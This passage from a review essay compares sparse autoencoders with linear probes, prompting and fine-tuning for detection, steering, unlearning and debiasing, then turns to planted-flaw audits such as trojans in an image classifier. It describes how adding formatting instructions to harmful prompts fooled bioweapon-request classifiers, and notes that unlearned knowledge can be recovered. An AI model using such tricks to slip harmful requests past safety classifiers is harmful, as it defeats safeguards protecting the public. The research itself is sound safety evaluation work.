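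They then turned to the harder conditions in which readable inputs were supposed to help.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Pool with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of training labels flipped at random | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
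| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for eight datasets, 300 examples each | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of the four conditions. The practitioner still chose them often, on up to 40 datasets in a condition. With very little data, this was partly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. The SAE probe scored higher on some individual datasets with noisy labels but not on average, although Smith and colleagues read the study as showing an advantage for SAE probes when labels are badly corrupted. The researchers got similar results for the first three conditions on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

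The distribution-shift tests also show why SAE probes failed to generalise. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the test texts were French translations. The SAE's latent for living rooms by itself scored 0.99 on the English test data but 0.64 on the French texts. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. It was largely detecting English words rather than the concept suggested by its description, "mentions of living rooms".

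To check whether irrelevant latents also contributed to the drop, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the out-of-distribution score on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the score had dropped by much more when the data changed. So the latents that looked relevant were themselves unreliable. This undermines the original argument for SAE probes, which depended on latents with readable descriptions keeping their meaning in new settings.

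The researchers chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have favoured the baselines on tasks where the SAEs would have done better at another layer. But they also used test scores to narrow down the choice of SAEs, which slightly favours the SAEs.

### An advantage that mostly disappeared

Some results favoured SAE probes. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) reported preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting requests for help with biological weapons. The team trained classifiers on synthetic prompts. With max-pooling, which records the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt, the SAE classifier did as well as one trained on raw activations or slightly better. On a separate set labelled "human", the classifier trained on raw activations did slightly better.

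The two classifiers differed most out of distribution. When the researchers translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, the SAE classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. People had hoped for this kind of generalisation, and it is the opposite of what happened with the living-room latent. But the SAE had trained on a mix dominated by biology data, and the raw-activation classifier could not benefit from that extra data, so the comparison breaks Casper's rule that both methods get the same resources. It also covers only one subject, and Kantamneni and colleagues could not check it because they had no access to the data.

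They did investigate max-pooling. Anthropic's team had applied it to the baseline as well, taking the highest value of each activation separately. This works for latents, which are supposed to mean something individually, but single activations usually don't, and Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that it makes a poor baseline. They built a better one that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

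score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + … , where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / (exp(q·x₁) + exp(q·x₂) + … )

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, v is the direction that detects the property, and q determines how much weight each token gets. Training sets both v and q. Unlike a probe on the last token, this probe can use evidence from any token in the prompt, and it doesn't require an SAE.

When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6 percent, but that share fell to 8.7 percent once the baselines could also combine information across tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 datasets, but these percentages correspond to whole numbers of datasets only if the total is something like 46, which would make the wins one, nine and four. The apparent gain from max-pooling was therefore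 about eight datasets, and more than half of it disappeared with the fairer baselines.

The researchers also tried reducing each latent to on or off, which others had reported as helpful, but it made the results worse. Small informal tests have had mixed results. *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text* found that classifiers using latents from GPT-2 small did slightly better than several simple baselines. In *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, latents from two small models did worse than raw activations at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

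### Finding mistakes in datasets

SAEs were more clearly useful for inspecting the training data. Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated their harmful examples from their harmless ones and found that one responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They found other formatting differences too, and removed them before running the comparison. They then trained the linear probe on data that an SAE had helped to clean, so its near-perfect score partly reflects the SAE's usefulness. They thought they could probably have found the same problems without an SAE, but were not sure they would have.

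Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw in their biology data. The SAE classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or italic headings, as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. The researchers wrote three such instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier then labelled nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The SAE classifier had learned the same spurious cue as the other classifier, despite the hope that readable inputs would prevent this. But those readable inputs did allow the researchers to find the cue and exploit it.

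They also looked for an attack through the raw activations, using texts that strongly excited the activations with the largest weights. This suggested phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often. But this was a weak baseline because the method treated activations one at a time, while a linear probe detects a direction that combines all of them.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE with an ordinary linear probe on a dataset of human and AI-written text. An SAE latent for punctuation separated the two kinds of text with a score of 0.82, and the researchers discovered that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran the probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of unrelated text. The tokens it responded to most were also mainly punctuation, so the probe would have led them to the same flaw in the dataset.

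The other example was CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many sentences where it differed from the labels were in fact ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. A logistic regression trained on the faulty labels also identified many of the mistakes.

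On the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned, the latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression. This is consistent with the original theory, because a probe that uses a single latent has almost no capacity to learn the errors in its labels. But all three had about the same accuracy on the whole test set with the corrected labels, so the latent must have made more mistakes than the other two on the sentences whose original labels were correct.

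Kantamneni and colleagues still saw practical advantages in using SAEs to find flaws in data. Websites such as Neuronpedia already offer descriptions of latents, so looking for a flaw takes little effort. A linear probe's single direction mainly reveals the strongest pattern in the data, while a list of latents can reveal several weaker ones. Nobody in these studies measured how much time SAEs save or how many additional flaws they find, which would be the fair test of SAEs for cleaning data.

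### Newer designs and artificial data

SAEs have improved since 2023 on the metrics used to evaluate them, so early comparisons could be outdated. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Studies from 2026 have examined more closely why SAEs fall short. With a real model nobody knows the true features, so an SAE's failure could mean that the model doesn't represent concepts as directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. The features had some of the structure of real concepts. For example, a feature for dogs could be active only when the feature for animals was.

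Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent on how well it detected the known feature closest to it. They used F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected, and has a maximum of 1. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same artificial activations averaged 0.974. The comparison favours the probes, which had labels for every feature. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features. This was deliberate, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect any SAE for a real model to have too few latents for the model's features. Still, the result shows that SAEs can fail even when concepts really are directions.

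*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a problem with the positive results. Its experiments fixed core components of an SAE at random values instead of training them, and probes on a few latents still scored highly. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a high score for a selected latent is weak evidence that the SAE has discovered the concept.

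### Should even a perfect SAE win?

After seeing their results, Smith and colleagues doubted their original prediction and were no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution. Their experiment also left almost no room for an SAE to do so, since the linear probe already scored about 0.999. The experiment could show that SAEs lose information, which it did, but not that they have an advantage on harder tasks. Many of the 113 datasets in the other study left room for a better method to outperform the probes. For example, logistic regression scored about 0.75 at recognising politicians and 0.70 on a set of true-or-false questions about common sense.

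The mathematics gives some reason to think that a perfect SAE could do better. If an activation vector is a sum of features, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , then a linear probe with weights w computes

w·x = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

A linear probe therefore gives each feature a weight, but these weights can't all be set independently when there are more features than dimensions. In the earlier example with French, code and dogs, the three directions add up to zero, so the three weights must as well. A probe that gives French a positive weight has to give code or dogs a negative one. A classifier that receives the actual strength of each feature as input doesn't have this restriction.

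A French text that mentions a dog, with both features at strength 1, has the activation vector (0.5, −0.87). The linear probe from the earlier example, with w = (3, 1) and b = −2, gives 1.5 − 0.87 − 2 = −1.37, or a 20 percent probability that the text is French. The SAE's encoder assigns French a strength of 0.5, half the true value, so the SAE probe gives 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0, or 50 percent. But French at 1 and dog at 1 is the only combination of at most two directions with positive strengths that produces this vector. If a search method found that combination, the SAE probe would give 4 × 1 − 2 = 2, or 88 percent. If the training data contained few French texts about dogs, nobody would notice the linear probe's mistake until such texts turned up.

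Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this idea on a larger scale. They generated artificial data in which certain combinations of features appeared only in the test set. They compared linear probes and SAEs with sparse coding, an older technique that searches for the best combination of directions separately for each input. Given the true directions, sparse coding was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the directions itself, it beat the linear probe with up to 500 features, by 92 percent to 83 percent, but fell behind as the number grew. SAEs had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size. Replacing an SAE's encoder with sparse coding's search, while keeping the SAE's dictionary, didn't help much because the dictionary's directions were wrong.

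The theory behind their work also gives a sense of how much this could matter in large models. If m features exist and k are active at once, then, leaving out constant factors, the number of dimensions needed to recover them is

- with a search: k × ln(m / k)
- with a linear method: (k² / ln k) × ln(m / k)

For a million features with 100 active at a time, the search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions. If these assumptions hold for real models, linear probes should miss some concepts that a better method could recover.

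Sparse coding has so far shown very little benefit on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets with activations from Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy was 95.79 percent with sparse coding, 95.62 percent with a linear probe and 94.63 percent with an SAE. On the much smaller Pythia 70M, sparse coding reached 92.38 percent, while the SAE and the linear probe tied at 92.21 percent. The test data resembled the training data, because no public benchmark of natural text withholds particular combinations of concepts from training. Unseen combinations, where a good dictionary should help most, therefore remain untested on real models.

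The same is true of the case Sam Marks described in 2023, in which the labels can't distinguish the property of interest from something that always accompanies it. Before comparing the methods, DeepMind's team removed the spurious cues they had found, and the label noise in the larger study was random, so it didn't consistently favor a wrong answer. The experiments show that existing SAEs are worse than linear probes at detecting named properties when the labels are reasonably good. They provide much less evidence about misleading labels, where mechanistic tools were expected to have the best chance of beating probes.

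### Is a linear probe an interpretability tool?

Linear probes, which win these comparisons, also work on a model's internals, and researchers disagree about whether probing counts as interpretability. In an appendix, Kantamneni and colleagues call probing "a fundamental tool in neural network interpretability", although they use it as the baseline that SAEs have to beat. Bricken and colleagues regard classifiers built on latents as interpretable, but not those built on raw activations. Among the critics of 2023, Segerie counted probing as interpretability and Greenblatt did not.

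A probe detects information without revealing how the model computed it, so it doesn't explain the model's behaviour as mechanistic interpretability aims to. Research on circuits and SAEs also contributed little to the success of probes, since neuroscientists were using linear classifiers to study brains before others applied them to artificial networks in 2016. One can still learn something about a probe by checking which texts it responds to, as the punctuation example shows, so the distinction Bricken and colleagues draw is less sharp than it sounds.

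The choice of definition changes the verdict on the claim that interpretability tools lose to simple baselines:

| What counts as interpretability | What the comparisons found | Verdict for detecting named properties |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods that try to explain the model's computation, including SAEs | A simpler method usually does better | Borne out |
| Any method that uses the model's internals, including probes | One interpretability tool does better than another | Undecided |

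Casper's and Greenblatt's predictions fit the narrower definition, and the studies support both. Segerie claimed that people would probably do better without interpretability, but his use of the term includes linear probes. Testing his claim would therefore require comparing probes with methods that don't use the model's internals, such as a classifier that reads only the text or a second language model instructed to flag harmful requests. Neither of the two main studies did this. The near-perfect linear probe in DeepMind's experiment still gives some reason to doubt his broader claim, since Smith and colleagues concluded that such probes could already monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

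## Controlled comparisons: steering, removing knowledge and fixing bias

A probe only reads a model's activations, but many proposed uses of interpretability require changing the model, for example to steer it towards a topic, remove dangerous knowledge or stop it from relying on a misleading cue. SAEs seem well suited to this because every latent comes with a direction that researchers can add to the activations and a description that suggests what adding it will do. These uses also have different baselines, including prompts, further training, directions computed from labelled examples and, in one case, deleting some words from the data.

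### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built the benchmark behind most of the argument about SAEs and steering. They took concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents and tried to make Gemma 2 models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

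score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores zero, as does one that repeats the concept until it stops making sense. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 on the other ratings scores 1.5.

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra weights on texts that contain the concept. The difference-of-means method averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations as it runs. SAE steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction instead.

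On average, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615, difference of means 0.239 and SAEs 0.165. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at most 17 percent of the SAE-steered answers scored above zero on all three ratings, compared with at least 45 percent of the prompted answers. The table shows the scores on Gemma 2 9B, with a separate set of concepts for each layer.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
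|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The latents in the last row were chosen using labelled examples, which removes one of the SAE's disadvantages, but this made no difference. A latent that detects a concept well may not be any good at producing it.

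The choice of concepts both hurt and helped SAEs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the published descriptions of latents are poor. A poor description hurts only the SAE, because a method that trains on examples of the description learns the described concept, while the latent doesn't change. But every concept also came from a latent, so the SAE always had a candidate latent, which isn't guaranteed when developers start with a concept of their own.

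### Did later work close the gap?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed the choice of latents. People usually describe a latent by the texts that activate it, but steering depends on what the latent does to the output. They measured the two separately. They applied the logit lens to a latent's direction to list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the best-placed token on the list became.

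Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. A latent in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength it made the model write "school" over and over. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

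When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, SAE steering scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, which makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But when they reran the test without the filter, SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filter improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2, and the rest of the reported improvement came from differences in the evaluation.

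They used a different language model as the judge and drew a new sample of instructions. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer first. For example, if two answers are rated (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2), scoring them separately gives zero for both, but averaging the ratings first gives (1, 2, 1) and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, so their SAE scores are not strictly comparable with the 0.602 and 0.580 that AxBench reports for LoRA.

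The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and prompting still cover the full list. A developer can use the filter to choose which latents to try, but not to decide what to do about a concept whose latent fails.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the problem was in the latents' descriptions instead. They matched latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their posts. To find the matches, they tested how well a latent's activity in a post predicts the tag. With these labels, SAE steering on several forums did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

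This comparison also favors SAEs. Prompts scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because the new labels are simpler, but the LoRA figure comes from the original, harder concepts. The procedure also kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so the SAE largely determined which concepts were tested. Jørgensen and Hansen have better evidence for the narrower claim that these latents cause the model to write about the topics they are named after. On the concept rating alone, SAEs scored nearly as high as prompts. They still did worse on fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than in products.

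One result does favour SAEs over prompts. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asked models to write a question about a topic and steered them towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. For five of the seven kinds, steering Gemma 2 9B with a combination of 100 latents produced the intended kind more often than a prompt did. The steering directions came from at least 10,000 example questions of each kind. Morise reports the best result from 17 steering strengths and two settings of another parameter, subject to a minimum for fluency, while a prompt has no strength to adjust. The only other baseline was another SAE method, so it is unclear whether a plain difference of means from the same examples would have done as well.

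In earlier work that Wu and colleagues mention, Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in the code it generated, and did better than the baselines they tried. This is a real downstream task, and success is easy to check without a language model as judge, but the task is very narrow. Regular expressions have a distinctive notation, so a latent can detect them from a few characters, and an ordinary program could find them in the finished code and request another attempt. Deception and harmful intent can't be detected in either of these ways.

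Overall, better choices of latents and labels have brought SAEs closer to fine-tuning. On AxBench's kind of task, no SAE result has matched prompting.

### Removing knowledge

A developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons so that no prompt can bring it out. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this with SAEs on two small Gemma models. They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. For the older model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

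The first test used a single latent that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99 percent. Changing the answer required setting the latent to a negative value whenever it became active. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer with an equally high probability, and its score on unrelated questions did not fall until the value passed −30. The intervention produced a wrong answer for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options.

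To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues selected latents that were often active on texts about biological weapons and rarely on Wikipedia articles, and made 10, 20 or 50 of them negative at once. They compared this with RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous texts while trying to preserve them on others. Both methods could remove about the same amount of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers about history, geography, computer science and ageing, but seemed to do less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. They concluded that SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve a lot before the method could compete with fine-tuning.

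They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by keeping the original latents as triggers but pushing the activations along randomly chosen latents. On the newer model, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage, as expected if the directions are meaningful. On the older model, the random directions worked just as well, so the SAE apparently served only to detect biology questions, and almost any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

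The baseline, RMU, also has weaknesses. After RMU, one model chose option A on 62 percent of questions, which looks more like disruption than forgetting. Other researchers have recovered much of the knowledge RMU removes, by deleting a single direction from the model's activations. The SAE method leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model still has the knowledge. It could only protect a model that users reach through its developer's servers. At least one later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), is more optimistic about the SAE approach.

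### Fixing bias

SHIFT, which Sam Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), addresses the problem of misleading labels that Marks had raised in the 2023 debate. Stephen Casper was among those who praised the method. The task was to train a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting gender. The rules did not allow the use of any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

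SHIFT finds the latents that contribute most to the classifier's decisions. A person then looks at what each one responds to and marks those that concern gender, which SHIFT switches off. The resulting classifier depended much less on gender and was better at recognising female professors and male nurses. An ordinary linear probe could not have done this with the same labels.

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, showed that the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the biographies also does well. Both methods require someone to know that gender is the problem, whether they are deleting words or marking latents in SHIFT. Neither needs extra labels, but deleting words doesn't require an SAE.

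Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and said he was less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated cues. He still thought the principle was sound. Deleting words works here because pronouns and other obvious words reveal a person's gender. The case that concerns him is separating what a model believes from what it thinks people want to hear, and no list of words does that. He knows of only one other kind of technique that can remove a known cue without labelled data that isolates it, and it arguably counts as interpretability too. Another researcher replied that the problem might rarely arise in practice, since a developer could put the effort interpretability requires into collecting better data.

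SHIFT therefore counts as a success against linear probes but not against every simple method. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a cue that word deletion can't handle.

### Do the descriptions describe the model?

A tool can do worse than other methods in these comparisons and still accurately describe what a model computes. One way to test its description is to apply the tool to an untrained network. If the results look as good as they did for the trained model, they cannot be evidence of what the model learned in training.

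Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found latents that seemed interpretable, with automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. For these scores, a language model describes a latent from example texts, then uses that description to predict which other texts will activate the latent.

Defenders of SAEs replied that the scores were mostly at fault. A random network still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can easily learn latents that respond to one word, and these are the easiest latents to describe and predict. The examples that Heap and colleagues printed from random networks were of this kind. Anthropic had run the same control on a small one-layer model in its first SAE paper, in 2023. The SAE for the random network had many single-word latents, but Anthropic's researchers could not interpret most of the others,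 whereas the SAE for the trained network had many that they could interpret.

This is a good defence of SAEs, since trained networks do seem to yield richer latents. But it also means that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Randomising the SAE instead of the network leads to a similar conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with partly random components came close to fully trained ones on interpretability scores and at editing a model's behaviour.

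Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the problem extends well beyond SAEs. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

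They propose also running every analysis on randomised copies of the network, and accepting a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. In their own trial on probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They consider this a very weak test. Even in trained networks, several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence, and a comparison with random weights can't show which is right.

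Probes, like SAEs, fail this test, but the failure matters less for a probe used only as a detector than for an explanation of what the network learned. A probe that reliably flags harmful requests is useful even if the information was already in the words and the network's training contributed nothing.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested the assumption behind SAE steering more directly. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs and six levels of sparsity on three small models. They gave each SAE an automatic interpretability score and a steering score based on AxBench, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient. Leaving ties aside, this is

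τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order)

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better at steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and roughly absent for the least sparse. This fits what Arad and colleagues found, since the interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, while steering depends on how it affects the model's output.

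Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token, without considering their descriptions. This gave steering scores 52.5 percent higher on average than choosing them by Arad and colleagues' output score. The study's October 2025 preprint, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, also reports that the largest of the three models had the smallest relative improvement from this method.

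When each SAE contributed only its best steering latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. This could be partly a statistical effect, because that selection makes a weak correlation harder to detect. Even so, choosing the SAE whose latents are easiest to describe does little to help steer a model.

### What this means for listing a model's features

Enumerative safety requires more of SAEs than any of these tasks. Someone who reads a list of features and declares a model safe has to assume that nothing important is missing, that the descriptions are right, and that a model without a dangerous feature lacks the corresponding ability.

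The evidence is against all of these assumptions for current SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen warn that an SAE's latents may not be a complete list, and cite work showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different ones. Descriptions based on when a latent is active are often a poor guide to what it does. And in the experiment on bats and antibiotics, the model gave the right answer even with the relevant latent at zero, so the inactive latent didn't mean that the model couldn't use that knowledge.

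So Segerie was right that lists of features would not make models safe, at least with the tools available so far. His reason was that no feature is dangerous in itself. These experiments cannot test that, because the lists fail at an earlier stage.

Marks thinks people who valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety should now change their minds considerably. He had never relied on that hope himself, and had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations. He also thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.

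### Choice of task, tuning and cost

Marks also complained that researchers have been poor at choosing tasks where interpretability had a realistic chance of helping. AxBench illustrates the difficulty. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so asking for a concept is the easiest way to get it, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that this can make the prompting baseline seem unfair. That doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the result. But steering would have a better chance on a behaviour that persists despite instructions, and AxBench's average is little evidence about such cases. One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they help.

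The scores depend heavily on how the evaluation is run. When Arad and colleagues reran it, the SAE scores rose by 0.10 at one layer and 0.25 at the other, before they filtered any latents. Both increases are larger than the 0.07 by which difference of means leads SAEs in AxBench's averages, so the order of those two methods is uncertain. Prompting's lead is much more certain, because it scores more than 0.5 above even the filtered latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly consider existing benchmarks on real language models too noisy to show which SAE designs are better.

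In the later studies, SAEs have mostly been tuned more than the methods they were compared with. Arad and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, and Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20, with 20 answers at each strength. Neither study did a similar search for better prompts, and both took their LoRA scores from AxBench instead of tuning LoRA again. This advantage weakens the evidence that SAEs come close to LoRA and strengthens the evidence that they perform worse than prompting.

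None of these scores accounts for the compute an SAE requires. Researchers normally train one on hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and need a separate one for each layer they want to study. Choosing latents with the output score then takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor, or roughly 27 hours for an SAE with 16,000 latents. A difference of means requires only running the model on some labelled examples, and a prompt requires no training. An SAE is easier to justify if many people share it, as they do with Gemma Scope, or if one investigator wants to examine thousands of concepts. It is hard to justify for changing a single known behaviour unless the simpler methods have already failed.

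## Tests with planted flaws: can the tools find what is hidden?

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew from the start which property they wanted to detect or change. Someone auditing an ordinary model for deception doesn't know what to look for, and nobody can confirm the answer afterwards. To make the answer checkable, one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second team searches for the misbehaviour with a fixed set of tools and level of access. The first team then compares the second team's answer with the flaw it planted. If some searchers can read the model's activations and others can only talk to it, the results bear on Segerie's claim that people would find deception by behavioural means.

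### Casper's two challenges

Stephen Casper ran an early version of such a test in February 2023, using hidden rules instead of flaws. He had complained that researchers picked tasks they already knew how to explain, so he invented two labelling rules and trained a small network on each. He challenged others to recover each rule as a short program and to show how the network worked. He and Neel Nanda offered a $1,500 donation to charity as a prize. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn won both parts within months, sooner than Casper expected.

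The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), the key step was examining a layer of 200 neurons near the output. When they compressed its activations to two dimensions, the images fell along two lines that formed a V. They used feature visualisation, the method Casper had criticised, to see what each neuron responded to. They counted 48 neurons that detected a particular handwritten 1, 31 that detected its photographic negative, and 121 that did nothing. The network put an image in class 1 if either group of detectors responded strongly, and otherwise in class 0. A rule based on this explanation matched the network's label on 96.2 percent of images.

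They also tested the explanation by intervening. For images that resembled the negative, disabling the 31 neurons reduced the network to chance performance, while disabling the 48 had little effect. For images that resembled the 1, the reverse was true. In a stricter test, they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should be equivalent according to their explanation. The network's labels stayed the same in 93 to 94 percent of cases.

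Casper's actual rule used the distance between an image and the handwritten 1, and assigned class 1 when the distance was very small or very large. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had used a dot product instead. If x is the image, t is the handwritten 1 and every pixel of t is purely black or white (0 or 1), the two are equivalent:

Σ|xᵢ − tᵢ| = Σtᵢ − 2Σxᵢ(tᵢ − ½)

The distance therefore falls exactly as the dot product of x with t − ½ rises. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted only that he had published the handwritten 1 as a hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used it, and another person used it to find the rule by experimenting with the model, without looking inside. Casper was confident that the winners would have succeeded without the hint, but the episode shows how easily a test of this kind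 can be spoiled when people can find the answer without studying the model's internals.

The second network, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of whole numbers into two classes according to a rule with several odd conditions, such as whether x² is less than 200√y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network chose its labels but did not recover the rule. They argued that nobody could, because the network had never learned it. Almost all the computation took place in the embeddings, the vectors it assigns to its input numbers. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". As he understood it, the network labelled each point by interpolating between nearby training examples and contained no compact program. He took this as a reason to expect little from thorough explanations of larger models. The result also counts against the hope of extracting knowledge from models, since a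 good explanation of this network still didn't reveal the rule behind its data.

Two people solved both challenges by hand, but the networks were tiny, so the result addresses Casper's complaint about cherry-picked tasks better than his doubts about scale.

### Trojans in image classifiers

Casper's next test used a much larger network, ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in it, which are hidden associations that make a network give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Casper told Filan that finding trojans resembles finding deceptive alignment, because in both cases the trigger for the bad behaviour is something that ordinary training and testing will not include.

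| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face produces "bullfrog" | 92 to 98 percent |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in some texture | Jaguar fur produces "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82 to 100 percent |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork produces "cicada" | 31 to 43 percent |

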